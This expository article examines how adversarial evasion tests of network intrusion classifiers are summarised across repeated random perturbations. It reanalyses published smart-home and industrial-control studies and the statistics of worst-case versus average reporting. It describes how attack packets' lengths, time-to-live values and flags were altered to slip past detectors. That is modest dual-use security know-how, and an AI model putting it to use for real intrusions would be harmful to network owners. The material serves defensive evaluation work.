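# Worst-case and average results in adversarial tests of classifiers

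## How a classifier is tested against altered inputs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as network packets into malicious and benign. Engineers usually measure its accuracy on unaltered data. When someone could gain from a wrong label, engineers also run an adversarial test, in which they deliberately alter inputs and count how often the classifier mislabels them. The alteration often involves chance, so testers repeat it. For example, Anthi, Williams and colleagues altered the same attack packets twenty times in *Hardening machine learning denial of service (DoS) defences against adversarial attacks* (2021).

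A test repeated twenty times gives twenty scores, but a results table usually has room for only one. The tester can report the average score, the lowest score, or a stricter figure that counts an input as lost if any of its twenty altered versions got past the classifier. These figures can differ widely on the same data. The choice matters because people use such tests to choose between classifiers. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, offered their attack method partly as a way for designers to select models on better information.

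### Evasion attacks and threat models

One example of a classifier is an intrusion detection system, which watches a network and labels each packet malicious or benign. The classifier receives each packet as a row of numbers called features, such as its length in bytes, its time to live (a limit on how many hops it can make before a router discards it), and flags with the value 0 or 1. The classifier has learned from packets with known labels. An attacker may be unable to interfere with that training but still controls the packets they send afterwards. They can pad a packet, reset its time to live or flip a flag, hoping that it resembles ordinary traffic closely enough to get the benign label.

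An adversarial sample is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier will mislabel it. Altering an input this way is an evasion attack, which *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field, distinguishes from poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data.

No test covers every possible attacker, so a careful tester begins with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker trying to evade an intrusion detector, for example, wants a malicious packet labelled benign and has little use for the opposite mistake. The attacker may know everything about the classifier ("white-box") or only what they can learn by sending it inputs and observing its responses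 ("black-box"). Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

An attacker's capability is harder to define for network traffic than for images, because an altered packet must still work. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) describes an attack that shifts the statistics of malicious flows towards those of benign ones. The attack cannot use negative values or fractional packet counts, and it must leave categorical features such as the protocol unchanged, so it can alter 23 of 29 features. These rules do not guarantee that a real attacker could produce the resulting traffic. Capability also includes the attempt budget, which is the number of tries an attacker is allowed for each input or goal.

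### Four classifiers

The comparisons that matter here involve four kinds of classifier, in the versions that come with Weka, a widely used machine-learning toolkit.

A decision tree is a branching series of tests on single features. A packet starts at the top, each test sends it down a branch, and the leaf it reaches gives its label. Weka's J48 builds its tree with Ross Quinlan's C4.5 algorithm, which at each step selects the test that best separates the classes in the training data.

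A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, 100 by default according to Weka's *RandomForest* documentation. Training fits each tree to its own random resample of the training data and chooses each split from a small random subset of the features. Because the trees differ, an alteration that moves a packet across a threshold in one tree may not change the combined output.

A Bayesian network is a graph of which features depend on which, with a probability table at every node. The classifier picks the most probable label given the packet's features. Witten (2016), in the Weka manual, explains that the software first sorts numeric features into bins, so a change within one bin has no effect. Under the default settings, each feature may have only one parent, and the network in the manual's example reduces to "naive Bayes", in which every feature depends only on the class.

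A support vector machine treats packets as points in space and searches for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. In Weka's implementation, SMO, the boundary is flat with a polynomial kernel of exponent 1 and can curve with an exponent of 2.

Once trained, all four classifiers always give the same packet the same label, so if a tester attacks one of them twenty times and gets different scores, the differences come entirely from the alterations. At default settings, only the random forest depends on chance during training, because it uses a random seed for resampling and choosing features. Weka's *J48* page also lists a seed, but only for an optional form of pruning, and the data alone determine an unpruned tree. Weka's *SMO* page lists one alongside an internal cross-validation that is off by default. For Bayesian networks, Weka's *K2* search has a random-order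 option, and *Bayesian network classifiers in Weka* mentions alternative searches, such as simulated annealing, that rely on chance throughout.

The type of classifier also limits the choice of attack. Many attacks follow a gradient, which shows which small change to the input would most increase the classifier's error. Trees and forests have no usable gradient because their output changes in jumps. *Wild Patterns* mentions two remedies: a more complex search, or an attack on a substitute model that does have gradients. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses a substitute to attack its random forest, while its attacker has complete knowledge of the neural networks. A cruder method, which works on any classifier, is to draw new feature values at random from the range common among benign packets, without consulting the model.

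Before any attack, the tester needs to know how well the classifier does on ordinary data, and k-fold cross-validation is a standard way to find out. The tester divides the data into k equal parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. Accuracy on the training data can overstate how well a classifier does on new data. In Witten's example, a J48 tree labels all 14 of its training records correctly but gets 5 of the 14 wrong under tenfold cross-validation.

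### Precision, recall and weighted F1

For an intrusion detector, a true positive (TP) is a malicious packet that gets the malicious label. A false positive (FP) is a false alarm, a benign packet with the malicious label, and a false negative (FN) is a malicious packet that passes as benign. Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, give the usual formulas:

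$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of attacks that the detector catches. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of the two and stays close to the lower one, so a detector with perfect precision and 10% recall has an F1-score of only 18%.

These formulas are for the "malicious" class, but the "benign" class also has a precision, recall and F1-score. Weighted F1 is the average of the per-class F1-scores, weighted by class size (Weka, *Micro averages in multi-class classification*, 2019). In the manual's 14-record example, one class has nine records and an F1-score of 0.737, and the other has five records and an F1-score of 0.444, so the weighted F1 is (9 × 0.737 + 5 × 0.444)/14, or 0.632.

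Under attack, weighted F1 behaves in a way that is easy to misread. Suppose the test data contain N malicious and N benign packets, the detector raises no false alarms, and it catches a fraction r of the malicious packets. On the malicious class precision is 1 and recall is r, which makes the F1-score 2r/(1+r). On the benign class recall is 1, since every benign packet gets the right label. But (1−r)N malicious packets get the benign label too, so benign precision is N/(N + (1−r)N) = 1/(2−r), and the benign F1-score works out at 2/(3−r). With equal classes each score counts for half:

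$$F_w = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2r}{1+r} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3-r}$$

| Share of attacks caught (r) | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 95.0% |
| 80% | 89.9% |
| 50% | 73.3% |
| 20% | 52.4% |
| 0% | 33.3% |

A detector that misses every attack still scores 33.3%, because half of the test data is benign traffic that it labels correctly. (If it raises no alarms, precision for the malicious class is zero divided by zero, so that class's F1-score is set to 0 by convention, which is also the limit of the formula.) Going from perfect detection to none therefore lowers the score by 66.7 percentage points. A drop of 26.7 points means that the detector missed half of the attacks.

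The drop in weighted F1 for each point of recall lost grows from about half a point when detection is near perfect to about 1.1 points when it is near zero. A reader who mistakes a fall in weighted F1 for an equal fall in the detection rate will usually underestimate how much the detection rate has fallen.

The floor depends on the mix of benign and attack traffic. If 90% of the test packets were benign, a detector that missed every attack but raised no false alarms would score 85.3%. False alarms would lower that score. Leaving out the benign packets would not solve the problem because, as *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* points out, precision on an attacks-only test set is 1 by construction and false alarms cannot be measured.

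The attack success rate is a more direct measure. It is the share of attacked inputs or goals on which the attack succeeds, which here equals 1−r. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) compares eight evasion attacks on fifteen detection models and notes that evaluations often report this rate separately from detection performance. The paper proposes a single index that combines the attack success rate with balanced accuracy and macro-F1, a version of the F1-score that gives every class equal weight.

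### Three summaries of a repeated attack

Now let the tester repeat the attack. A perturbation iteration is one complete pass in which every attacked input gets a fresh alteration. (In work on gradient attacks, "iteration" often means a single step of the search for one adversarial sample, which is something else.) With n attacked inputs and K perturbation iterations, the results fill a table of n rows and K columns. Write $e_{ik} = 1$ if the altered version of input i in iteration k gets past the classifier, and 0 if the classifier catches it. The evasion rate in iteration k is the average of its column:

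$$E_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_{ik}$$

The iteration average is the mean of these K column figures. The worst iteration is the single column with the highest evasion rate. For the per-input worst case, the tester works along the rows instead, and marks an input as lost if there is a 1 anywhere in its row:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} E_k, \qquad \text{worst iteration} = \max_k E_k, \qquad \text{per-input worst case} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_k e_{ik}$$

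The same definitions apply to recall and weighted F1, with "highest evasion" replaced by "lowest score". The benign packets do not change between iterations and the classifier is deterministic, so the number of false alarms stays constant. In the balanced setting with no false alarms, weighted F1 rises whenever recall rises, so the worst iteration is the same for both measures.

Five malicious packets and three iterations are enough to pull the summaries apart:

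| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Any iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet 1 | evades | caught | caught | evades |
| Packet 2 | evades | evades | caught | evades |
| Packet 3 | caught | evades | evades | evades |
| Packet 4 | caught | caught | evades | evades |
| Packet 5 | caught | caught | evades | evades |
| **Evasion rate** | 40% | 40% | 60% | 100% |

The average evasion rate is (40 + 40 + 60)/3 = 46.7%, which is the chance that a packet picked at random evades the classifier with one of its three alterations, also picked at random. The worst iteration is the third, at 60%. An attacker who had to send all five packets together would get that share through if they happened to draw the most favourable of the three passes. The per-input worst case is 100%, since every packet got through at least once. An attacker who could retry each packet separately would get all of them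 through within three tries.

With five benign packets in the test set and no false alarms, the same results give a weighted F1 of 75.1% on average, 67.0% in the worst iteration and 33.3% in the per-input worst case. Robustness loss is the score on unaltered data minus the score under attack, in percentage points. For a detector that was perfect before the attack it comes to 24.9, 33.0 or 66.7 points, depending on the summary. (The average here is the mean of the three F1-scores. Putting the average recall into the formula gives 75.3%, a slightly higher figure, because the curve bends.)

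The iteration average is never higher than the evasion rate in the worst iteration, which is never higher than the per-input worst case. How far the per-input worst case is above the other two depends on whether the same inputs evade the classifier each time. If packets 3 and 4 had evaded in the first two iterations and packets 3, 4 and 5 in the last, the column figures would still be 40%, 40% and 60%, with the same average and worst iteration. But packets 1 and 2 would never have got through, so the per-input worst case would be 60%. From the column figures alone, a reader can conclude only that the per-input worst case is at least as high as the worst column and no higher than the sum of all the columns, or 100% if the sum is greater.

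Further iterations can raise the worst-iteration and per-input worst-case figures but never lower them, whereas the average may move either way and tends to settle. A worst-case figure is therefore hard to interpret without K, the number of iterations. A large n can also overstate the amount of evidence. At the full strength of the attack in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, 15,000 trials amounted to one model decision repeated 15,000 times, so the effective sample size was one.

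Testers also use these tables to improve classifiers. In adversarial training, they add adversarial samples with their correct labels to the training data and retrain the classifier. In the 2020 study of industrial control systems, Anthi and colleagues found that the scores of a random forest and a J48 tree fell by 16 and 20 percentage points under attack, then improved after retraining. A fair test of the retrained classifier has to use altered inputs that were not in its training data, such as those from other columns of the table. Even this test may be too easy, since all the columns come from the same method of altering packets. Carlini and colleagues warn that using one attack for both training and testing is likely to overestimate robustness, because the defence can be overfitted to that attack and remain vulnerable to others.

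## The smart-home intrusion study and its twenty iterations

The 2021 smart-home study by Anthi and colleagues reports both the average and the worst score over twenty perturbation iterations of the same attack on four classifiers. The two scores differ by at most half a percentage point. The study's best-known figure, a fall of 47.2 points, depends far more on the choice of classifier and altered features than on whether the average or the worst score is used.

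### The testbed and the data

The network traffic came from household devices on the Cardiff University campus: two cameras, a smart plug, a lamp, an Amazon Echo Dot, and two hubs with motion and door sensors. Anthi's doctoral thesis, *Detecting and Defending against Cyber Attacks in a Smart Home* (2022), describes how the researchers produced ordinary traffic by fixing sensors to an office door, putting the lamp on a timer, and asking the Echo Dot for jokes and the weather. A laptop on the same network launched the attacks. The adversarial test used only denial-of-service (DoS) attacks, which flood a device with requests until its owner can no longer use it.

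The researchers extracted 41,236 DoS packets and 110,390 benign ones, then discarded benign packets at random until the classes were equal in size. They used about 60% of each class for training and the other 40%, 16,495 packets per class, for testing. With equal classes, a detector that missed every attack would again have a weighted F1 of about 33.3%.

Seven Weka classifiers went through tenfold cross-validation at their default settings. J48 (without pruning), the random forest, the Bayesian network and the support vector machine (SVM) reached 99.9%, and naive Bayes reached 99.7%. Anthi and colleagues attribute these scores to the distinctive lengths and times to live of DoS packets. It probably helped that all the attacks came from one laptop. The top four classifiers also scored 99.9% on the test set and went on to the adversarial test.

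### Eight features and twenty passes

The imagined attacker has the password for the home's wireless network. They can watch ordinary traffic, learn what it looks like and send a flood of packets made to resemble it. Denial-of-service (DoS) attacks suit this test because each packet is independent of the others, so an attacker can change its header without breaking the attack.

To decide what to change, the researchers used a Weka filter to rank features by information gain, or how much knowing a feature's value reduces uncertainty about a packet's class. They then chose eight features that ranked well or that an attacker could plausibly control.

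| Feature | Meaning | Weight | Alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| len | packet length in bytes | 0.873 | random value from 54 to 194 |
| tcp.time_delta | time since the previous packet | 0.731 | raised in 5% steps, up to 50% |
| ip.flags.df | "do not fragment" | 0.675 | set or unset at random |
| ip.flags.mf | "more fragments follow" | 0.298 | set or unset at random |
| ip.ttl | time to live | 0.178 | random value from 30 to 70 |
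| tcp.flags.urg | urgent data | 0.021 | set or unset at random |
| tcp.flags.cwr | response to congestion | 0.021 | set or unset at random |
| tcp.flags.ecn | echo of a congestion signal | 0.021 | set or unset at random |

The two numeric ranges come from the benign packets. Their lengths run from 52 to 1,514 bytes, with a large group between 54 and 194. Their times to live run from 1 to 255, with a large group between 30 and 70. Anthi and colleagues call the approach crude and say it assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the data and the trained model. But an attacker could make the random draws with only the feature ranking and the benign ranges.

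The researchers altered each feature alone and then altered seven together, leaving out tcp.time_delta to see what happens when an attacker changes the packets but not the rate of the flood. That makes nine feature sets. For each one they generated twenty iterations of altered packets "to avoid bias", taking their inspiration from cross-validation. In their worked example, a DoS packet 94 bytes long with a time to live of 64 became 147 bytes and 37 in the first iteration, 64 bytes and 36 in the second, and 129 bytes and 66 in the third. (The tcp.time_delta set is the odd one out. Its alteration follows a schedule instead of a random draw, and the paper does not explain how ten 5% steps become twenty iterations.)

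In each iteration, altered versions replaced all 16,495 DoS packets in the test set, while the benign packets stayed the same. In the notation used earlier, n is 16,495 and K is 20, so each classifier was tested on 329,900 altered packets per feature set.

### The average and the worst iteration

These are the iteration averages for weighted F1, in per cent:

| Altered feature | J48 | Random forest | Bayesian network | SVM |
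|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except tcp.time_delta | 52.7 | 79.8 | 89.3 | 67.7 |
| ip.flags.df | 73.3 | 91.5 | 99.5 | 73.4 |
| ip.ttl | 68.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| ip.flags.mf | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 89.3 |
| len | 99.1 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 99.9 |
| Each of the other four | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

Altering the seven features together reduced every classifier's performance the most. Altering single features had less consistent effects, and the most affected classifier varied by feature. The paper's text lists len among the features that affected no model, but the Bayesian network lost 3.3 points when len was altered.

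The time-to-live result is a little surprising, because the attack tools had given the original packets a default value of 64, which is already in the benign range, so the alteration only changed values within that range. J48 still lost 31.7 points, probably because its branches had come to depend on the default.

For the seven-feature attack, Anthi and colleagues also name the iteration that hurt each classifier most:

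| Classifier | Iteration average | Worst iteration | Its number | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J48 | 52.7 | 52.6 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 79.8 | 79.5 | 7 | 0.3 |
| Bayesian network | 89.3 | 89.0 | 19 | 0.3 |
| SVM | 67.7 | 67.2 | 20 | 0.5 |

The gaps between average and worst-iteration robustness loss are small compared with the losses themselves. The loss is 47.2 points on average and 47.3 in the worst iteration for J48, 32.2 and 32.7 for the SVM, 20.1 and 20.4 for the random forest, and 10.6 and 10.9 for the Bayesian network. Because each gap is a difference between two rounded numbers, J48's could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.2 points. This comparison does not test whether the gaps are larger than chance alone would produce.

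Each of the four classifiers performed worst on a different iteration. The researchers appear to have generated one series of twenty iterations per feature set and used it for all four classifiers. If so, no single draw was the hardest for more than one classifier.

The paper also gives average weighted recall under the seven-feature attack: 60.2% for J48, 70.5% for the SVM, 80.5% for the random forest and 89.5% for the Bayesian network. Benign packets, which the classifiers almost always label correctly, carry half the weight in each figure. Of the altered attacks alone, J48 caught only about 20%, the SVM 41%, the random forest 61% and the Bayesian network 79%.

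### Recomputing J48's score

For J48, the paper prints confusion matrices, which show how many packets of each class received each label. Readers can use them to check the scores.

| Attack | DoS packets caught | DoS packets missed | False alarms | Weighted F1 from these counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16,495 | 0 | 1 | 99.997% |
| ip.flags.df | 8,245 | 8,250 | 1 | 73.3% |
| ip.ttl | 6,901 | 9,594 | 1 | 68.2% |
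| All except tcp.time_delta | 3,345 | 13,150 | 1 | 52.6% |

The number of false alarms stays at one because the attack doesn't alter benign traffic. For the same reason, *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) treats false positives as irrelevant to its evasion tests and mainly reports recall. Anthi and colleagues describe the change in their matrices as a rise in false positives, but by the usual definition the new errors are false negatives.

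The last row of the table takes a few steps to work out. On the DoS class, J48's F1-score is

$$F_{\text{DoS}} = \frac{2 \times 3{,}345}{2 \times 3{,}345 + 1 + 13{,}150} = 0.337$$

and on the benign class it is

$$F_{\text{benign}} = \frac{2 \times 16{,}494}{2 \times 16{,}494 + 1 + 13{,}150} = 0.715$$

The classes are equal in size, so weighted F1 is the midpoint of their F1 scores, 52.6%. This matches J48's worst iteration, while its average is 52.7%. The matrix also gives a weighted recall of 60.1%, compared with the published average of 60.2%. The matrix therefore cannot be a rounded average of the twenty iterations. It appears to record one iteration that was slightly worse than average.

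The paper does not say which iteration the matrix comes from. Iteration 1 is an obvious candidate, since its published score is also 52.6%, but other iterations may have rounded to the same figure. Even if the matrix comes from iteration 1, the researchers may have printed it because it was the first, not because it was the worst. For the two single-feature attacks, the recomputed scores agree with the averages, and the paper names no worst iteration to compare them with.

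A gap of 0.1 points is small when counted in packets. With one false alarm and ordinary rounding, an average of 52.7% corresponds to between 3,354 and 3,373 packets caught. The matrix has 3,345, a difference of 9 to 28 packets out of 16,495.

The paper gives J48's score before the attack as 99.9%, but the score in J48's matrix is 99.997%, which would normally round to 100.0%. Correcting the baseline would raise J48's loss from 47.2 to 47.3 points, the same increase as replacing the average with the worst iteration.

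### What the headline figure selects

According to the abstract, performance fell by "a maximum of 47.2 percentage points". This figure is the largest of 36 averages over the twenty iterations, one for each combination of nine feature sets and four classifiers. The published score did not fall in 23 of the 36 combinations.

| Summary of the fall in weighted F1 | Points |
|---|---|
| Average over all 36 combinations | 6.1 |
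| J48, average over the nine feature sets | 11.8 |
| Seven-feature attack, average over the four classifiers | 27.5 |
| Seven-feature attack on J48, iteration average (the headline) | 47.2 |
| Seven-feature attack on J48, worst iteration | 47.3 |

Choosing J48 over the average of the four classifiers adds almost 20 points, while choosing the worst iteration over the average one would add 0.1. If the headline result is exaggerated, the choice of classifier and features is therefore a more likely cause than the choice of iteration.

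Taking the maximum over feature sets is easy to justify, because an attacker chooses which features to alter and has no reason to bother with a congestion flag that makes no difference. The average of 6.1 points mostly reflects how many harmless alterations the researchers happened to try. Taking the maximum over classifiers is harder to justify, because the defender chooses the classifier. A household protected by a random forest faces a loss of 20.1 points under this attack, so the 47.2 figure is of very little use to it. The abstract does call that figure a maximum, so it misleads only readers who take it as typical of the four classifiers.

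To retrain each classifier, Anthi and colleagues took a random 10% of the altered packets (1,650) from the iteration that had reduced its performance most. They added these packets to the training data and tested the retrained classifier on the remaining iterations. Average weighted F1 against the seven-feature attack rose to between 99.1% and 99.9%. Choosing the worst iteration for retraining did not affect the study's headline result.

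The thesis adds little about the iterations. It covers only J48 and names iteration 1, at 52.6%, as the worst. It confirms that the retrained tree was tested on iterations 2 to 20. Like the paper, it gives the average without the twenty separate scores or any measure of their spread, and it does not identify which iteration produced the confusion matrix.

Anthi's thesis also reports the largest fall inconsistently, as 47.2 points in the results, 31.7 in the chapter's introduction and 31.6 in the conclusions. The 31.7-point fall came from altering the time to live alone, so the most likely explanation is that the introduction refers to a different feature set. The highest and lowest figures differ by more than 15 points for the same classifier, and the choice of iteration plays no part in the difference.

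### A grid of settings instead of repeats

The group's earlier study of industrial control systems used an attack with no random iterations, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which uses a neural network's gradients to find the features that would most change its output if altered. The study's data came from a scaled-down power grid with two generators and four relays, built by Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The researchers ran JSMA on their own neural network, then tested a random forest and a J48 tree on the altered data.

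JSMA has two settings, θ and γ. One controls how far a feature moves and the other how many features move, but the paper is inconsistent about which does which. The researchers tried many combinations and reported one score for each. Each score therefore comes from a different attack, although the table looks much like one of repeated runs. The random iterations of the smart-home attack, by contrast, differ only by chance.

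The falls of 16 and 20 points in the 2020 version of the study each come from a single setting of θ and γ. Before the attack, the random forest had an F1-score of 0.67 and J48 had 0.66. At θ = 0.2 and γ = 0.4, the random forest caught 12,630 altered attacks and missed 9,732, with 6,149 false alarms. Those counts give a weighted F1 of 0.51, a fall of 16 points. (The text prints 0.57, apparently a misprint, since that would be a fall of only 10 points.) At θ = 0.1 and γ = 0.3, J48's counts give 0.46, a fall of 20 points.

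The researchers described the random forest's setting as the best one for an attacker and took both classifiers' retraining data from these damaging settings. An average over the grid would have been very different, because the random forest's score rose under most settings and J48's rose by 3 points under two.

Anthi and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2021, after rebalancing the data so that benign records outnumbered malicious ones in the test set. The falls had shrunk to 6 points for the random forest and 11 for J48. The 6-point fall, from 0.61 to 0.55, is again a worst case, taken at the two most damaging settings. The text does not link the 11-point fall to any setting.

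The published matrices do not show where the 11 comes from. They seem to contain an error, because the two classifiers' benign rows are swapped after the attack, even though the attack does not change benign data. Swapping them back reproduces the random forest's 0.55. For J48, at the setting that supplied its retraining data, the corrected counts give a fall of about 8 points.

Even the random forest, whose weighted F1 fell by only 6 points, had a 20-point drop in detection rate. It caught 1,930 of 3,596 malicious records (53.7%) before the attack and 1,206 (33.5%) after it. Weighted F1 fell less because benign records made up 71% of this test set.

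The largest drop in performance across a grid of settings is a fair summary if the attacker can find the setting that causes it. That is doubtful in this study, because the attacker has the data and knows the features but not the detector's exact configuration, and would have to try out settings on the detector or a good imitation. An average over the grid is no better, since it depends on which settings the researchers chose to include.

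Reporting the whole range of results avoids having to choose a single figure. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* gives F1, precision, recall and the false positive rate at every strength of its attack. A reader can then pick the strength that suits a particular attacker and check whether a detector with high recall is robust or just flags everything.

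## The case for reporting the average over iterations

The twenty perturbation iterations in the smart-home study differ only in the random numbers that set the new feature values. If one iteration scores lower than the rest, its random numbers happened to favor the attacker. The classifier is the same in every iteration, so a tester who drew new numbers would expect roughly the average score.

On this view, reporting the worst iteration is a form of selection bias because it treats the most extreme of several noisy results as typical. This makes noise look like a loss of robustness. A tester could make any classifier look worse just by running more iterations, without learning anything new about it.

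The average also estimates a clearly defined quantity, the score a defender should expect when an attacker alters every packet at random and sends each one once. That is close to what matters in a denial-of-service flood, because the attacker cares how many packets get through, not which ones. J48 missed about 80% of the altered packets, and that share would typically vary by only about 0.3 percentage points between floods of 16,495 packets. The worst iteration estimates the worst result in twenty such floods, and few defenders have a reason to care about twenty in particular.

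### How far the worst score falls below the average

Suppose the K scores are independent draws from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. It is easiest to start with the highest score, which is below some value x only if all K scores are. If one standard normal draw is below x with probability Φ(x), all K are below x with probability Φ(x) to the power K. Differentiating that gives the probability density of the highest draw, and averaging x over this density gives its expected value, where φ is the density of a single draw:

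$$c(K) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, K \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{K-1} \, dx$$

Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, use the same integral for the best of several training runs. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the lowest score is expected to be as far below the mean as the highest is above it:

$$E[\text{lowest of } K \text{ scores}] = \mu - c(K)\, s$$

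A University of Washington table gives c(K) for samples of up to 39 draws. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the expected distance between the lowest and highest draws for K = 100 as 5.015 standard deviations, and c(100) is half of that.

| Iterations (K) | c(K) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Going from 5 iterations to 100 slightly more than doubles the expected gap between the average and the worst score.

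The other ingredient is s. If every altered packet has the same chance r of being caught, and each packet gets its own random draws, then the number caught follows a binomial distribution, and recall has a standard deviation of √(r(1−r)/n). To convert this into weighted F1, multiply it by the slope of the F1 curve. With equal classes and no false alarms, weighted F1 is r/(1+r) + 1/(3−r), so

$$s \approx \left[\frac{1}{(1+r)^2} + \frac{1}{(3-r)^2}\right] \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

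In practice some packets are probably easier to disguise than others, which makes this value of s an upper bound. Write $p_i$ for the chance that the classifier catches packet i, and r for the average of these chances. The variance of recall from one iteration to the next is then

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i) = \frac{r(1-r) - \mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n}$$

The more the packets differ, the larger Var($p_i$) is and the less the scores vary. In the extreme case, the classifier always catches half of the packets and never catches the other half. Recall is 50% in every iteration, so the worst iteration equals the average.

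The bound fails if packets share their random draws. If a single coin flip set a flag for every packet in an iteration, the packets would all evade detection or all be caught, and the scores would vary far more than the bound allows. The smart-home study appears to have drawn separately for each packet. When only the "do not fragment" flag was random, J48 caught 8,245 of 16,495 packets, or 49.98%, which is what separate coin flips would produce if the flag decided the label.

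### The smart-home gaps compared with chance

The published recall figures are enough to work out how large a gap could arise by chance in the seven-feature attack. The table uses n = 16,495 and K = 20, and gives standard deviations and gaps in percentage points.

| Classifier | Altered attacks caught | SD of recall | Slope of F1 | SD of weighted F1 | Expected gap, at most | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
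| J48 | 20% | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 61% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Bayesian network | 79% | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.3 |
| SVM | 41% | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.5 |

Chance can explain all of the observed gaps. The SVM's gap is slightly above its expected value, but it would vary by about 0.1 points between sets of twenty iterations, and rounding adds about another 0.1. There is no sign that any of the iterations named by Anthi and colleagues was a harder test than the others.

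Chance would also explain why each classifier had its worst score in a different iteration. If the worst iteration for each of the four classifiers were picked independently at random from the twenty, all four would differ about 73% of the time. An iteration with unusually dangerous packets, by contrast, might have been the worst for several classifiers at once.

J48's gap is oddly small, at most 0.2 points allowing for rounding. If every packet had the same chance of being caught, a gap that small would occur in about one test in a hundred. Differences between packets would shrink the expected gap, but J48's other results suggest that its packets had similar chances. It caught 50% of them when only the flag was random and 42% when only the time to live was. Multiplying the two gives 21%, close to the 20% it caught in the seven-feature attack, as if the result for every packet depended on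 the same two independent draws. Perhaps the twenty iterations were not fully independent, or one of the printed scores is slightly off. Either way, a gap smaller than chance predicts is not evidence that the average hides a weak point.

With 16,495 attacked packets, any single iteration gives a precise measurement, so it hardly matters in this study whether one reports the average or the worst iteration.

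### A test with 200 malicious inputs

Many tests are much smaller. Suppose a tester has 200 malicious and 200 benign packets, and a detector that was perfect before the attack now catches half of the altered packets. Its expected weighted F1 is 73.3%, a loss of 26.7 points. Recall has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the slope is 0.60, and s is 2.1 points. With twenty iterations, the worst result should be about 4 points below the average, so a tester who reports the worst result will report a loss of nearly 31 points.

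The same calculation for other sizes, with recall at one half, gives the expected inflation in percentage points:

| Iterations (K) | 200 malicious inputs | 1,000 | 16,495 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

These figures are again upper bounds, for the same reason. They also rely on the normal approximation, which is inaccurate when the classifier catches nearly all of the altered inputs or nearly none.

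The inflation depends more on the number of inputs than on the number of iterations. Using a quarter as many inputs doubles it, while doubling it by adding iterations takes about twenty times as many. Two studies that both report "the worst of twenty" can therefore have very different amounts of noise in their results.

The inflation could also make a defence look better than it is. If the tester reports the worst iteration before adversarial training and the average afterwards, a defence that did nothing would seem to recover 4 points with 200 inputs. The smart-home study avoids this because it reports averages before and after retraining.

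The worst score is also less stable than the average. If the tester repeated all twenty iterations on the same 200 packets with new random numbers, the average would typically move by about 0.5 points and the worst score by about 1.1. Neither figure includes the uncertainty about whether those 200 packets are representative, which only more packets would reduce.

### Picking the best run and picking the worst

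Most research on this kind of selection studies people who report their best result. The same mathematics applies to reporting the worst result, with the sign reversed. The incentives may be similar too, because a paper that proposes an attack looks stronger when it reports the classifier's worst iteration.

The largest of these studies, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026), used 2,047 datasets to measure how various testing errors inflate results. In one experiment, on 1,965 of the datasets, Roth trained the same kind of model with different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) and compared the best result with one not inflated by picking the best. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Logistic regression showed no inflation for any number of seeds, because its training produces the same model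 every time. For random forests, picking the best result inflated AUC by 0.012 with 5 seeds and by 0.026 with 100.

Those results test the formula for the expected extreme. If the formula holds, dividing each inflation by c(K) should give the same number, the typical standard deviation between seeds.

| Seeds (K) | Inflation of random-forest AUC | c(K) | Inflation divided by c(K) |
|---|---|---|---|
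| 5 | 0.012 | 1.16 | 0.0103 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 1.54 | 0.0104 |
| 25 | 0.021 | 1.97 | 0.0107 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 2.25 | 0.0107 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 2.51 | 0.0104 |

The last column is almost constant. Roth fitted a logarithmic curve to the inflation and called it an empirical pattern, but the expected maximum of normal draws explains the inflation just as well.

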